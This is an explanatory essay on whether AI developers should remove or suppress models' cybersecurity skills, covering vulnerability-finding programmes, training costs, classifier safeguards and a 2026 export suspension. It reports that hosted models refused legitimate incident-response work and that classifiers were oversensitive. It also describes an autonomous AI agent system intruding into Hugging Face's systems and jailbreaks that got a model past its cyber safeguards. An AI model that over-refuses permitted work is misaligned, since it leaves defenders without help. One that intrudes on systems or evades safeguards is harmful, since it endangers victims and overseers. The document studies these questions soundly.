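Roland and colleagues replied that the same question applies to filtering and that both methods would still help. They considered an attacker who gives a model a huge amount of virology text, hoping it will work out how to build a biological weapon. The developer of a hosted model can monitor that text and step in before the model answers. The attacker also has to pay for the model to process millions of tokens of information it would otherwise already know. In their view, making the model rederive the knowledge is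 at worst no better for the developer than leaving it in.

This is a good reply for virology in a hosted model. It is weaker for an open-weight model because nobody monitors what users give it, although they still have to find the text and pay for the computation. It is weakest for software flaws, where monitoring would not help much because an attacker looking for the 64-byte flaw would send the same source code as a programmer trying to fix it.

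## What security professionals lose when models will not help

Whether removing or suppressing a model's security skills is worthwhile depends partly on how much defenders lose when the model lacks those skills or refuses to use them.

### What the work involves

A model can check far more code for flaws than human reviewers have time to read. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* describes a tool that follows data from one file to another and reports each suspected flaw with its likely severity, the model's confidence that it is real, and instructions for reproducing and patching it. An attacker could use the reproduction instructions to trigger the flaw. CyberScoop notes that the same abilities help attackers scan a victim's systems for weaknesses. If the program is open source, the model can't tell from a scan request who is asking, because anyone can download the code.

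Penetration testers attack a client's systems, with the client's permission, to find out how far a criminal would get. A model can suggest where to look, test each idea, and combine small flaws into a route through the network. XBOW, which makes an automated penetration testing system, described Claude Mythos Preview as "substantially better than prior models at finding vulnerability candidates", according to The Hacker News (2026). A tester's request looks like an attacker's because both are trying to break in. Only the client's permission makes the tester's work legitimate, and a criminal can claim to have permission too.

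Malware analysts take hostile programs apart to learn what they do and how to detect them. A model can turn deliberately obscure code into a readable explanation, but a criminal who wants to reuse someone else's malware might make the same request. Some defenders also write attacks themselves. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, describes a team at the security company VulnCheck that writes exploits, runs them on targets it has built, uses the results to create detections, and then tries to get past those detections. If a model had no information about who was asking, it would be reasonable for it to refuse to help with that last step.

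Incident responders work out how an intruder got in, what they took, and whether they are still in the system. Much of this work is reading logs, which models do quickly. But these logs are full of the attacker's commands and tools, so a responder's request may contain more hostile code than a typical criminal's request does.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran into this problem in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion into part of its production systems by an autonomous AI agent system. The agents carried out many thousands of actions over a weekend and gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models or datasets. It uses a language model to separate real threats from routine security alerts, and this model helped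 detect the intrusion.

The team then had to find out what the intruder had done. It planned to have AI agents analyze the full log of more than 17,000 recorded events, including decoys, and started with leading hosted models. The analysis required sending these models large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face explains that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that Hugging Face later named the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

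The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. They ran it on their own machines, so the attack data and the credentials in it never left the company. They used the model to reconstruct the timeline, list the traces the intruder had left, work out which credentials it had touched, and separate the real damage from the decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days.

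On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruder was a combination of its own models, which it had been testing internally in versions that refused fewer cyber requests. It has since added Hugging Face to its programme for verified defenders.

Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own machines before an incident. It adds, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and it shared its experience with the providers. Rob T. Lee, writing for the security training organisation SANS, also recommends testing an open-weight model in advance. He argues that a process for requesting exceptions can't replace such a model during an emergency.

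This is strong evidence that refusals can block legitimate work at a critical time, but one case can't show how often this happens. The disclosure also omits how long the refusals delayed the work. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it had the staff and machines to switch to one quickly, and a commercial interest in recommending them. A hospital or a small firm would probably have struggled to switch as quickly.

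The team also depended on GLM-5.2 having the skill. If Z.ai had removed it before publishing the weights, the team would have had to read the log by hand or persuade a provider to lift its safeguards. A provider can lift safeguards for one customer because its model still has the skill, but lifting them would not restore a skill that had really been removed.

### The surge in recorded flaws

Defenders would also lose a way to find flaws before attackers do. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos models to search important software for vulnerabilities. In May, Anthropic reported that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company in the project, contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Techzine reports that business customers also patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in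 three weeks with Claude Security, which then ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a model with less restricted access.

The effect is visible in the public catalogue of software flaws, which gives each flaw a CVE number. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by November 13. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025.

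VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the flow of CVEs to AI-assisted searches for flaws. But part of the growth comes from record-keeping, because GitHub and VulnCheck both expanded their cataloguing and added old flaws, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) credits Anthropic directly with only 442 of these entries, about 0.5% of the year's total. Most of the AI-assisted finds must therefore come from other researchers and companies, so if one developer removed the skill from its models, the surge would slow only slightly.

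### Found, reported and fixed

Outsiders can follow only the open-source part of Anthropic's search, for which the company publishes a ledger. By November 2, according to Anthropic (2026), its models had found 37,966 suspected flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% of those as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 projects.

In its November review, VulnCheck called the results a "staggering failure". Anthropic had marked only 217 of the ledger's 7,349 entries as fixed. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives VulnCheck's counts for the rest: 4,866 flaws reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. On these figures, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them.

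That is probably too low. Anthropic counts 629 reported flaws, or about 12%, as patched. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that this number includes every reported flaw for which the maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. VulnCheck counted only entries marked "fixed" in the ledger. VulnCheck's September review, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), gave both figures, so we can compare how they have changed since then.

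| | September review | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Marked fixed in the ledger | 202 | 217 |
| Patched, by Anthropic's count | 421 | 629 |

Fixing had not stalled as badly as VulnCheck suggests. VulnCheck emphasises that Anthropic recorded only 15 more fixes in two months, but by Anthropic's broader count, maintainers patched 208 more flaws in about the same time. Neither count includes what partners such as Microsoft fix in their own products. Many of the reports were also new, as the ledger grew from about 2,300 reported flaws in September to nearly 5,100 in November. VulnCheck has a commercial interest, since it sells vulnerability data. Still, Anthropic's models produced almost 12,000 new candidate flaws in those two months, far more than anyone fixed.

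The work depends on human labor at several points, which limits how fast it can go. Somebody has to confirm that a suspected flaw is real, and Anthropic says this review limits how many flaws it can report. In October it began offering maintainers a tool to request a scan and check the findings themselves. By November, 3,225 of its 5,087 reports had gone to maintainers without review by an outside firm.

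Some maintainers did not find this worthwhile. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. The confirmation rate of 94.2% can be consistent with these results because it covers only findings that outside firms reviewed and includes real bugs that a project does not intend to fix. Garrity found a similar gap in severity ratings. Among the flaws that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

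Maintainers seem to fix more flaws when reports include better evidence. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI search that has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. He credits checking every finding and sending a reproducible proof with it. This is his own account of his project, but it fits what Mozilla's engineers told Anthropic about the reports they trusted. It also suggests that a model that will search for flaws but not prove them could make the backlog worse, because maintainers would have to do more of the checking themselves.

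### Whether finding flaws helps defenders more

One view is that finding and disclosing flaws favours defenders, because a single patch can protect every user who installs it and stop attackers who were secretly using the flaw. On this view, a burst of discoveries is mostly good news, because software makers are fixing flaws that had been there for years. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) argues that more vulnerabilities don't necessarily mean more risk, and points out that AI-assisted search lets Mozilla fix hundreds of problems in a single release.

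The other view is that users can end up more exposed if flaws are found faster than they are fixed. Attackers can learn where to look from a disclosure or a patch. If a new version of the program with the 64-byte flaw changes only its length check, anyone who compares the two versions can see what was wrong. Users who haven't updated are then in more danger than before. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once a fix exists, even if few people have installed it.

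The most direct evidence for the first view is that attackers use very few of the flaws that researchers publish. According to CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized*, VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited 422 of more than 40,000 flaws published in 2025. Cornelißen reports that the share has stayed at about 1.4% in 2026, despite the surge. Attackers don't seem to favor flaws found by AI. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) puts the share of those flaws exploited at 1% in July, and VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of the 442 found by Anthropic.

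If the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed the same while the total doubled, however, attackers are using about twice as many flaws as a year earlier. VulnCheck had recorded 1,363 exploited flaws for 2026 by mid-November. The latest figures may be too low, because exploitation often comes months after publication and nobody can count attacks that go unnoticed.

Google's count is much narrower but also rose. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google researchers recorded 141 flaws disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. They attribute the increase to attackers quickly turning dangerous known flaws into attacks, rather than to a surge in zero-days, flaws that attackers use before the software's maker knows about them. The researchers suspect that attackers use AI to compare patches and versions, which supports the concern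 about disclosure.

One of Google's examples shows how AI-assisted discovery can go wrong. An AI agent built by Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust software. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more within seven. Without the agent, the flaw might have stayed hidden longer, but an attacker might also have found it before a patch existed.

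Other measures also show that defenders have less time, but they differ on how much. VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. An adviser at Recorded Future, another security company, told Bloomberg that attackers' average time to exploit a flaw fell from 72 hours to 24 (Carrier Management, 2026). The two companies evidently measure different things, so only the downward trend is reliable.

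Patching faster has its own drawbacks. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. They also suggest that rushed patching contributed to a series of outages in November at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and other organisations, but the timing alone is weak evidence that it did.

Not every flaw needs an immediate fix. Help Net Security describes a forecast in which the number of urgent flaws stays flat even as the total rises, because few of the new ones are useful to attackers. The forecast of about 66,000 entries for the year was far too low, but the small share of exploited flaws supports its main point. Similarly, since October 26 the curl project has taken reports of low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where more people can help assess and fix them, and kept only the serious ones private.

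The flaws that models have found but nobody has reported carry a different risk. They endanger people only if they leak or someone else finds them. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched before Anthropic reported them, so other people were evidently finding the same flaws, and some of those people could be attackers. Google has also identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that Google believes was developed with AI. VulnCheck treats the rising number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger as a sign that others are finding the same flaws, but this is weaker evidence because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of the company's own findings.

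If attackers will soon find these flaws anyway, defenders gain by finding them first, provided they use the time to fix them. deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, expects AI to eventually make code harder to exploit than ever, but only after a dangerous transition. The defenders' head start might be roughly four to seven months, which is AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models trail hosted ones.

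Whether that is long enough depends on the project. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reports that a serious flaw took about two weeks to fix on average, and that some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic's reports averaged seven or eight per project, so a team that fixed that many one after another, at two weeks each, would need about 15 weeks. A project with as many reports as curl would run out of time unless most of them were minor or wrong, or it had help with checking and patching.

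## What removal would cost the developer

Removing a skill would hurt the developer as well as defenders. The developer may have to pay for extra training, sell a slightly worse model, and give up its security products, and it may lose customers to rivals that kept the skill. These costs differ greatly in size, and some matter much more to the developer than to anyone else.

### Paying for more than one training run

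A developer that wanted nobody to have a skill could filter the training data once and train a single model. In O'Brien and colleagues' biology experiments, filtering added less than 1% to the computation. Removal becomes expensive when the developer wants to keep the skill for some customers, because each filtered version needs its own training run. Anthropic calls that cost "prohibitive" for frontier models.

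Whether the cost is prohibitive depends on the price of a training run and the number of versions. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's cost estimates up to July 2026. The most expensive training run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. These estimates include energy and a share of the price of the hardware.

If a developer can include or leave out each of n topics, there are 2ⁿ possible versions. It would have trained one model anyway, so it has to pay for 2ⁿ − 1 extra runs. At an assumed $500 million per run, the cost would be:

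| Restricted topics | Possible versions | Extra runs | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | $0.5 billion |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | $1.5 billion |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | $7.5 billion |

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. One extra training run would take about 5% of that, which is expensive but affordable. Fifteen would take three-quarters of it and tie up machines the company needs for its customers and its next model. So "prohibitive" is a much better description of the cost of sixteen versions than of the cost of two.

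Few developers would need all sixteen versions. A developer could make just two, a public version without any of the four topics and a trusted version with all of them. This would take two runs, even if more topics were added. But a virology laboratory given the trusted version would also get hacking skills it had no use for.

The second version should also cost much less to develop than the first. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million on the final training runs for all the models it released. Much of the rest went to experiments and basic research, which a developer wouldn't have to repeat for a filtered copy.

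On the other hand, $500 million may be too low for the newest models. Poleg's chart covers only models for which Epoch AI has an estimate. An older Epoch AI study of 45 frontier models found that training costs were growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate, a training run would cost about 14 times as much after three years. Each version also needs its own safety tests.

A developer could avoid most of the repeated training runs by using GRAM or by teaching a filtered model the missing material afterwards, but the experiments on both methods went no further than models with 5 billion parameters.

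### The risk of a worse coding model

The filtering and GRAM experiments showed little loss of general ability, but the models they used were too small to program well. Nobody has compared two models good enough to sell as coding assistants, one trained with security text and one without.

Production models give only indirect evidence. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 programmed well despite Anthropic's efforts to limit their security skills, so a developer can leave out security exercises and still make progress in coding. But Anthropic did not report cutting security text from either model's training data, and nobody knows how well the models would have programmed with the exercises included.

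Even a small loss of quality could cost more than an extra training run. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. If a weaker coding model reduced that by 1%, the company would lose $168 million a quarter, or just over $500 million in nine months.

Customers do seem to notice quality. Revenue grew 45% over those three months, which was slow for Anthropic, and Mowshowitz attributes this partly to a period when its models compared poorly with rivals'. He writes that people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5. Those are the three Opus models for which Anthropic held back security training, but this is probably a coincidence. Mowshowitz doesn't connect the two, and he also mentions strong competition from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and customers' concerns about how long Anthropic keeps data from Fable. Still, a company whose sales depend this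 much on quality will be wary of any change that might harm its coding models.

### What security skills sell for

The market for these skills is growing quickly. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that worldwide spending on AI cybersecurity will reach $51.3 billion in 2026, nearly double the $25.9 billion of 2025. Presumably only part of this spending goes to the companies that develop the models.

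OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for cybersecurity customers. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, its fourth security model of the year, to a small group of approved customers. Shao reports that researchers used it to build working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. In August, Anthropic added Mythos 5 to its scanning tool, Claude Security (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). Three months later, it offered Mythos 5.2 to American government security teams (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders*, 2026). Google gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual cyber restrictions.

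These models are expensive. Forrester's *OpenAI’s Daybreak Promises To Improve AppSec But Introduces A New Pricing Model* lists Claude Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.7. Part of that premium was for general ability, since Mythos Preview was the stronger model overall. GPT-6 Cyber is a better guide to what customers will pay for the security skill itself. TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber*, an entry in a software directory, lists it at $20 for input and $100 for output, well above the prices of OpenAI's general GPT-6 models.

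At first, few customers could buy the strongest models. Forrester counts 12 founding partners and 40 other organisations with access to Mythos Preview, and Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports the expansion in June. Those roughly 200 organisations would each have had to spend over $800,000 in the third quarter to provide 1% of Anthropic's revenue. Some large banks might spend that much, but 1% would still be a very small part of Anthropic's business. The market for less restricted tools is wider. Techzine's *Anthropic Claude Security available to all Enterprise customers* reports that hundreds of organisations tried Claude Security before its general release to large business customers in April.

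The indirect losses might be larger. Shao writes that OpenAI sees security as an important way to sell more to businesses, and that it hired a chief revenue officer from the security software industry. A bank that buys its security tools from one developer may well buy its coding assistants from the same developer. The two products also complement each other. In presenting its scanning tool, Codex Security, OpenAI argues that AI agents now speed up software development so much that security review has become a bottleneck.

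The developers also give some of this away. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* describes a $1 billion commitment to subsidised access, training and support for essential services. Anthropic has a $35 million fund for open-source security and offers free scans to open-source projects. This help may win them customers later, but it also protects software whose users would not pay for a scan.

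The companies acknowledge that the skill can do harm. When it launched its programme for defenders in October, Anthropic (2026) said that frontier models "can be misused to exploit vulnerabilities". It justified the programme by noting that infrastructure operators and open-source developers are short of resources and that state-backed attackers have spent years getting into important systems. According to TrustList, OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cybersecurity risk on its own scale, up from "High" for the previous version, but still sells the model to customers it has approved. Removing the skill would give up the revenue and defensive uses that this kind of selective suppression preserves.

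### David Sacks's argument about Chinese models

In July 2026, Hugging Face revealed that it had switched to GLM-5.2. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar, responded that there was no reason to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese models perform without trouble. "We're only making ourselves less competitive," he wrote (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Sacks also cited a developer's claim that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker*). The developer said the job cost $250.

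The Hugging Face case is good evidence for Sacks's argument. Sorting through an intruder's logs doesn't require the best model, so the refusals lost the American companies some business and GLM-5.2 did the work anyway. The claim about the 15 bugs is much weaker evidence, because it is one user's account and SiliconANGLE gives no details of them.

For harder tasks, his argument depends on whether the Chinese models are as good. SiliconANGLE rates GLM-5.2 level with Fable 5, while Forlini, citing Business Insider, rates it level with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which are weaker. AISI's tests fit Forlini's account better, since the leading open-weight models were months behind on security tasks. Somebody who wanted a difficult browser exploit would therefore have lost some capability by switching to a Chinese model.

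Restrictions also do not appear to have driven away many paying customers. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Revenue understates how much people use Chinese models, because a company that downloads GLM-5.2 and runs it on its own machines may pay the developer nothing. Some customers would also switch to Chinese models even without refusals, since Kimi K3 costs about a third as much as Fable 5.

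Restrictions that are too weak can also cost a developer sales. Forlini reports that in June the Trump administration used export controls to block the distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after hearing about a jailbreak of Fable's cyber safeguards. It also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could give assurances about its safeguards. A developer that followed Sacks's advice might have been unable to sell its best model.

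Sacks was criticising refusals, which a developer can lift for a customer it trusts. His argument is stronger against removal, because the developer would no longer have the skill to offer that customer.

### Private costs and social costs

Attackers can switch models as easily as customers can, so restricting one prevents only the harm they could not cause with the best alternative. The restriction achieves very little if an open-weight model is just as good, but if that model is months behind, defenders gain that much time. Anthropic did not expect a long lead. Leodex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing* reports that the company warned in June that competitors might release similar models without safety measures within 6 to 12 months.

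When a good alternative exists, a restriction also does less harm to defenders, because they can use the alternative. The developer then bears most of the loss. If a software company switches from Anthropic to OpenAI, Anthropic loses revenue, but the software still gets its patches, so society loses little.

Attacks, by contrast, mostly harm people other than the developer. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the damage. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes the prospectus that Anthropic published before selling shares to the public. In the prospectus, Anthropic lists malware and attacks on infrastructure among the possible misuses of its models, and warns that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company that could never pay for the worst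 outcome has less financial reason to prevent it than society does.

The benefits also extend well beyond paying customers, since a patch protects everyone who installs it. A developer that looks only at its own income will therefore give too little weight to both the harm and the good that the skill does. This is a reason to distrust the developer's calculation, but it doesn't automatically favour removal.

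If rules required every developer to remove a skill, none would lose customers to a rival that had kept it. Companies do think this way about other safety measures. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will slow its development of frontier models only if the whole industry does. Common rules would not reduce the cost of training or any loss in coding ability, though, and defenders who needed the skill could not get it from another developer's model.

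A government also can't recall weights that a developer has already published, and its rules don't bind developers abroad. SiliconANGLE mentions reports that the American government might ban companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Such a ban would have stopped Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2 in July, but criminals would have ignored it.

### Where removal is cheap

Removal costs a developer least when the topic is narrow, few customers pay for it and the possible harm is severe. Detailed knowledge of how to make a pathogen more lethal meets all three conditions. If no customer should have that knowledge, the developer needs only one model, the filtered one. Chen and colleagues' filter for weapons text caused no significant loss in code or general knowledge. Few customers would leave because of the removal. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that misuse in fields such as biology could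 do even more harm than cyberattacks.

Removal costs more as the topic gets broader. Vaccine researchers and drug companies need a lot of virology, so a filter that removed all of it would create demand for a second version of the model, which would cost perhaps $500 million. A narrow filter avoids this expense but may leave much of the dangerous knowledge in place, as Chen and colleagues' filter did.

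## Blocking dangerous requests while leaving the skill in place

A developer can also leave a skill in the model and check every request before the model acts on it. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026 together with Claude Mythos 5. In its system card, Anthropic (2026) describes the two as configurations of one model with the same weights, so the company gets two products from one training run. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 goes to vetted partners with some of those safeguards lifted. Without the extra safeguards, Fable 5 could write the same browser exploits as Mythos 5, so Anthropic has suppressed the skill without removing any of it.

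### From request to answer

Suppose a programmer gives Fable 5 the program with the 64-byte flaw and asks for help. Safety classifiers check both the request and the model's response. At launch, the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, building rival frontier models, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). If no classifier triggers, Fable 5 answers with effectively the same performance as Mythos 5.

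If a classifier triggers on a request in Anthropic's apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice saying so. Companies that connect their own software to Fable 5 get a block and the reason for it by default, but they can choose to have another model answer.

Handing a request to Opus 4.8 annoys customers less than refusing it, but also withholds less. With its safeguards off, Opus 4.8 can find flaws and write some working exploits. Anthropic runs classifiers on Opus 4.8 too, so it will still refuse some of these requests. Fable 5's classifiers mainly hold back the extra skill that Mythos 5 has over Opus 4.8, which is already on sale.

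The classifiers did well in early tests. When Anthropic ran its cyber tests with the handover switched off, they kept Fable 5 from making any progress, though nobody was trying to evade them. An outside tester sent single requests for help with planning attacks, writing exploits and avoiding detection. Fable 5 complied with none of them, even when the tester added one of 30 published jailbreaks.

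### Four kinds of security request

In July, Anthropic published the categories that its classifiers should tell apart.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware; sabotaging power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; developing exploits | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
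| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests but still block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging; investigating a break-in | Allow |

Anthropic accepts that defenders also do some of the prohibited things. The VulnCheck team, for example, tries to evade its own detections. Anthropic blocks this work anyway because it thinks attackers would gain far more from it.

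Security professionals make high-risk requests as part of their daily work. Anthropic writes that legitimate cases differ from harmful ones in who is doing the work and under what authorization. A classifier that reads only the conversation can't check either, so Fable 5 blocks these requests from legitimate penetration testers as well as criminals.

Safeguards can block requests that the rules allow. Anthropic's benign category includes incident response, log analysis and taking malware apart, the kind of work Hugging Face's team was doing in July when hosted models refused to help. By Anthropic's definitions, any block on such work on Fable 5 was a mistake.

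### Why the line for finding flaws keeps moving

Defenders badly need Fable 5's skill at finding vulnerabilities, so Anthropic aims to block only "high-uplift" finding. Uplift is how much a model adds to what a person could already do with other available tools. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find and help fix flaws that other widely available models can find, but the classifiers should block requests to find flaws that only Fable 5 or a top human expert could find. Under a separate rule, the classifiers should also block requests to generate exploits automatically.

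The reasoning is that an attacker gains nothing from Fable 5 if another model would do the same job, while a defender who gets refused loses time. But this makes the rule depend on what competitors sell. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A model that revealed the flaw just before then would have given attackers something no other tool could, but a model that does the same today adds nothing, because every scanner now detects it.

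The line between requests to block and requests to allow can move quickly. Leading open-weight models are only months behind hosted ones on security tasks, so by next year a free model will be able to find many flaws that only the best model can find today. Anthropic's own releases also move the line. Opus 5, which nearly matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws, became available to everyone about six weeks after Fable 5.

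The rule is hard to apply because a classifier has to assess a request before anyone knows what the search will find. The same request to check a program could turn up the 64-byte mistake or a flaw that no other model would find. Checking the answer as well helps only if the classifier can determine how hard the flaw would have been for other models to find.

A second problem is that as long as models keep improving, the rule can only loosen. If every developer measures uplift against the others' models, each release gives the rest a reason to allow more, and no developer's rule limits how much skill becomes available in total.

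### Why most blocked requests are harmless

When harmful requests are rare, even an accurate classifier can block more harmless requests than harmful ones. In a hypothetical example, users send one million security requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A classifier that catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones would block 990 harmful requests and 49,950 harmless ones.

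| | Sent | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 990 | 10 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 49,950 | 949,050 |

The classifier makes 50,940 blocks, and only 990 of them, or 1.9%, stop anything harmful. In general, if p is the share of requests that are harmful, c the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it flags, then

share of blocks that are correct = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

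Catching every harmful request would raise the share of flagged requests that are harmful to only 2.0%, because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. Cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 1% would raise that share to 9%. A developer who wants fewer customer complaints should therefore focus on lowering the false-positive rate.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows the real values. The company said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions, but that figure covers all sessions, most of which presumably had nothing to do with security. People who work in security must have run into the classifiers much more often.

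### The safety margin

Anthropic blocks some harmless requests on purpose. A classifier in effect rates how dangerous a request looks, and the developer sets the threshold for blocking. A low threshold stops more disguised or ambiguous attacks, but it also blocks many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these probably harmless requests the safety margin. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

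Suppose the developer in the invented example widens the margin, so that the classifier catches 99.9% of harmful requests but flags 10% of harmless ones. It now stops nine more harmful requests and blocks another 49,950 harmless ones, or 5,550 for each additional harmful request stopped. That could be worthwhile if the nine requests would have led to attacks on hospitals and the customers with harmless requests merely got an answer from a slightly weaker model, but not if the nine came from curious students and the other customers were trying to contain a break-in.

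The margin also protects against jailbreaks. Someone who pushes slightly past the boundary gets an answer to a request that was probably harmless, and is still some way from anything dangerous. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a class of them. Testers in Anthropic's bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 before its release without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK's AISI made progress towards one in a short test.

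### The June 2026 suspension

Three days after the release, the American government imposed export controls on both models. The controls applied to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

The cause was a report from researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. They had prompted Fable 5 in a way that got it to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Kahn (2026) writes in *‘Fix this code’* that the report reached the Trump administration partly through a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

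As Just Security noted, the government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. The best evidence of its concern is a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that he feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Administration officials also considered the bypass serious. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that they described a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5.

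Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports the administration's side, as David Sacks gave it in public. He claimed that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything. The source said that in the first call, Anthropic was given no details and was only asked to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

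Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the flaws as minor, already known and discoverable by other public models. It warned that recalling models over such findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments". After two weeks of testing, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that all eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

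About 100 security experts agreed, signing an open letter that said models like Mythos 5 are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that the signers also thought Fable 5's safeguards were so oversensitive that they became a joke in the field on launch day.

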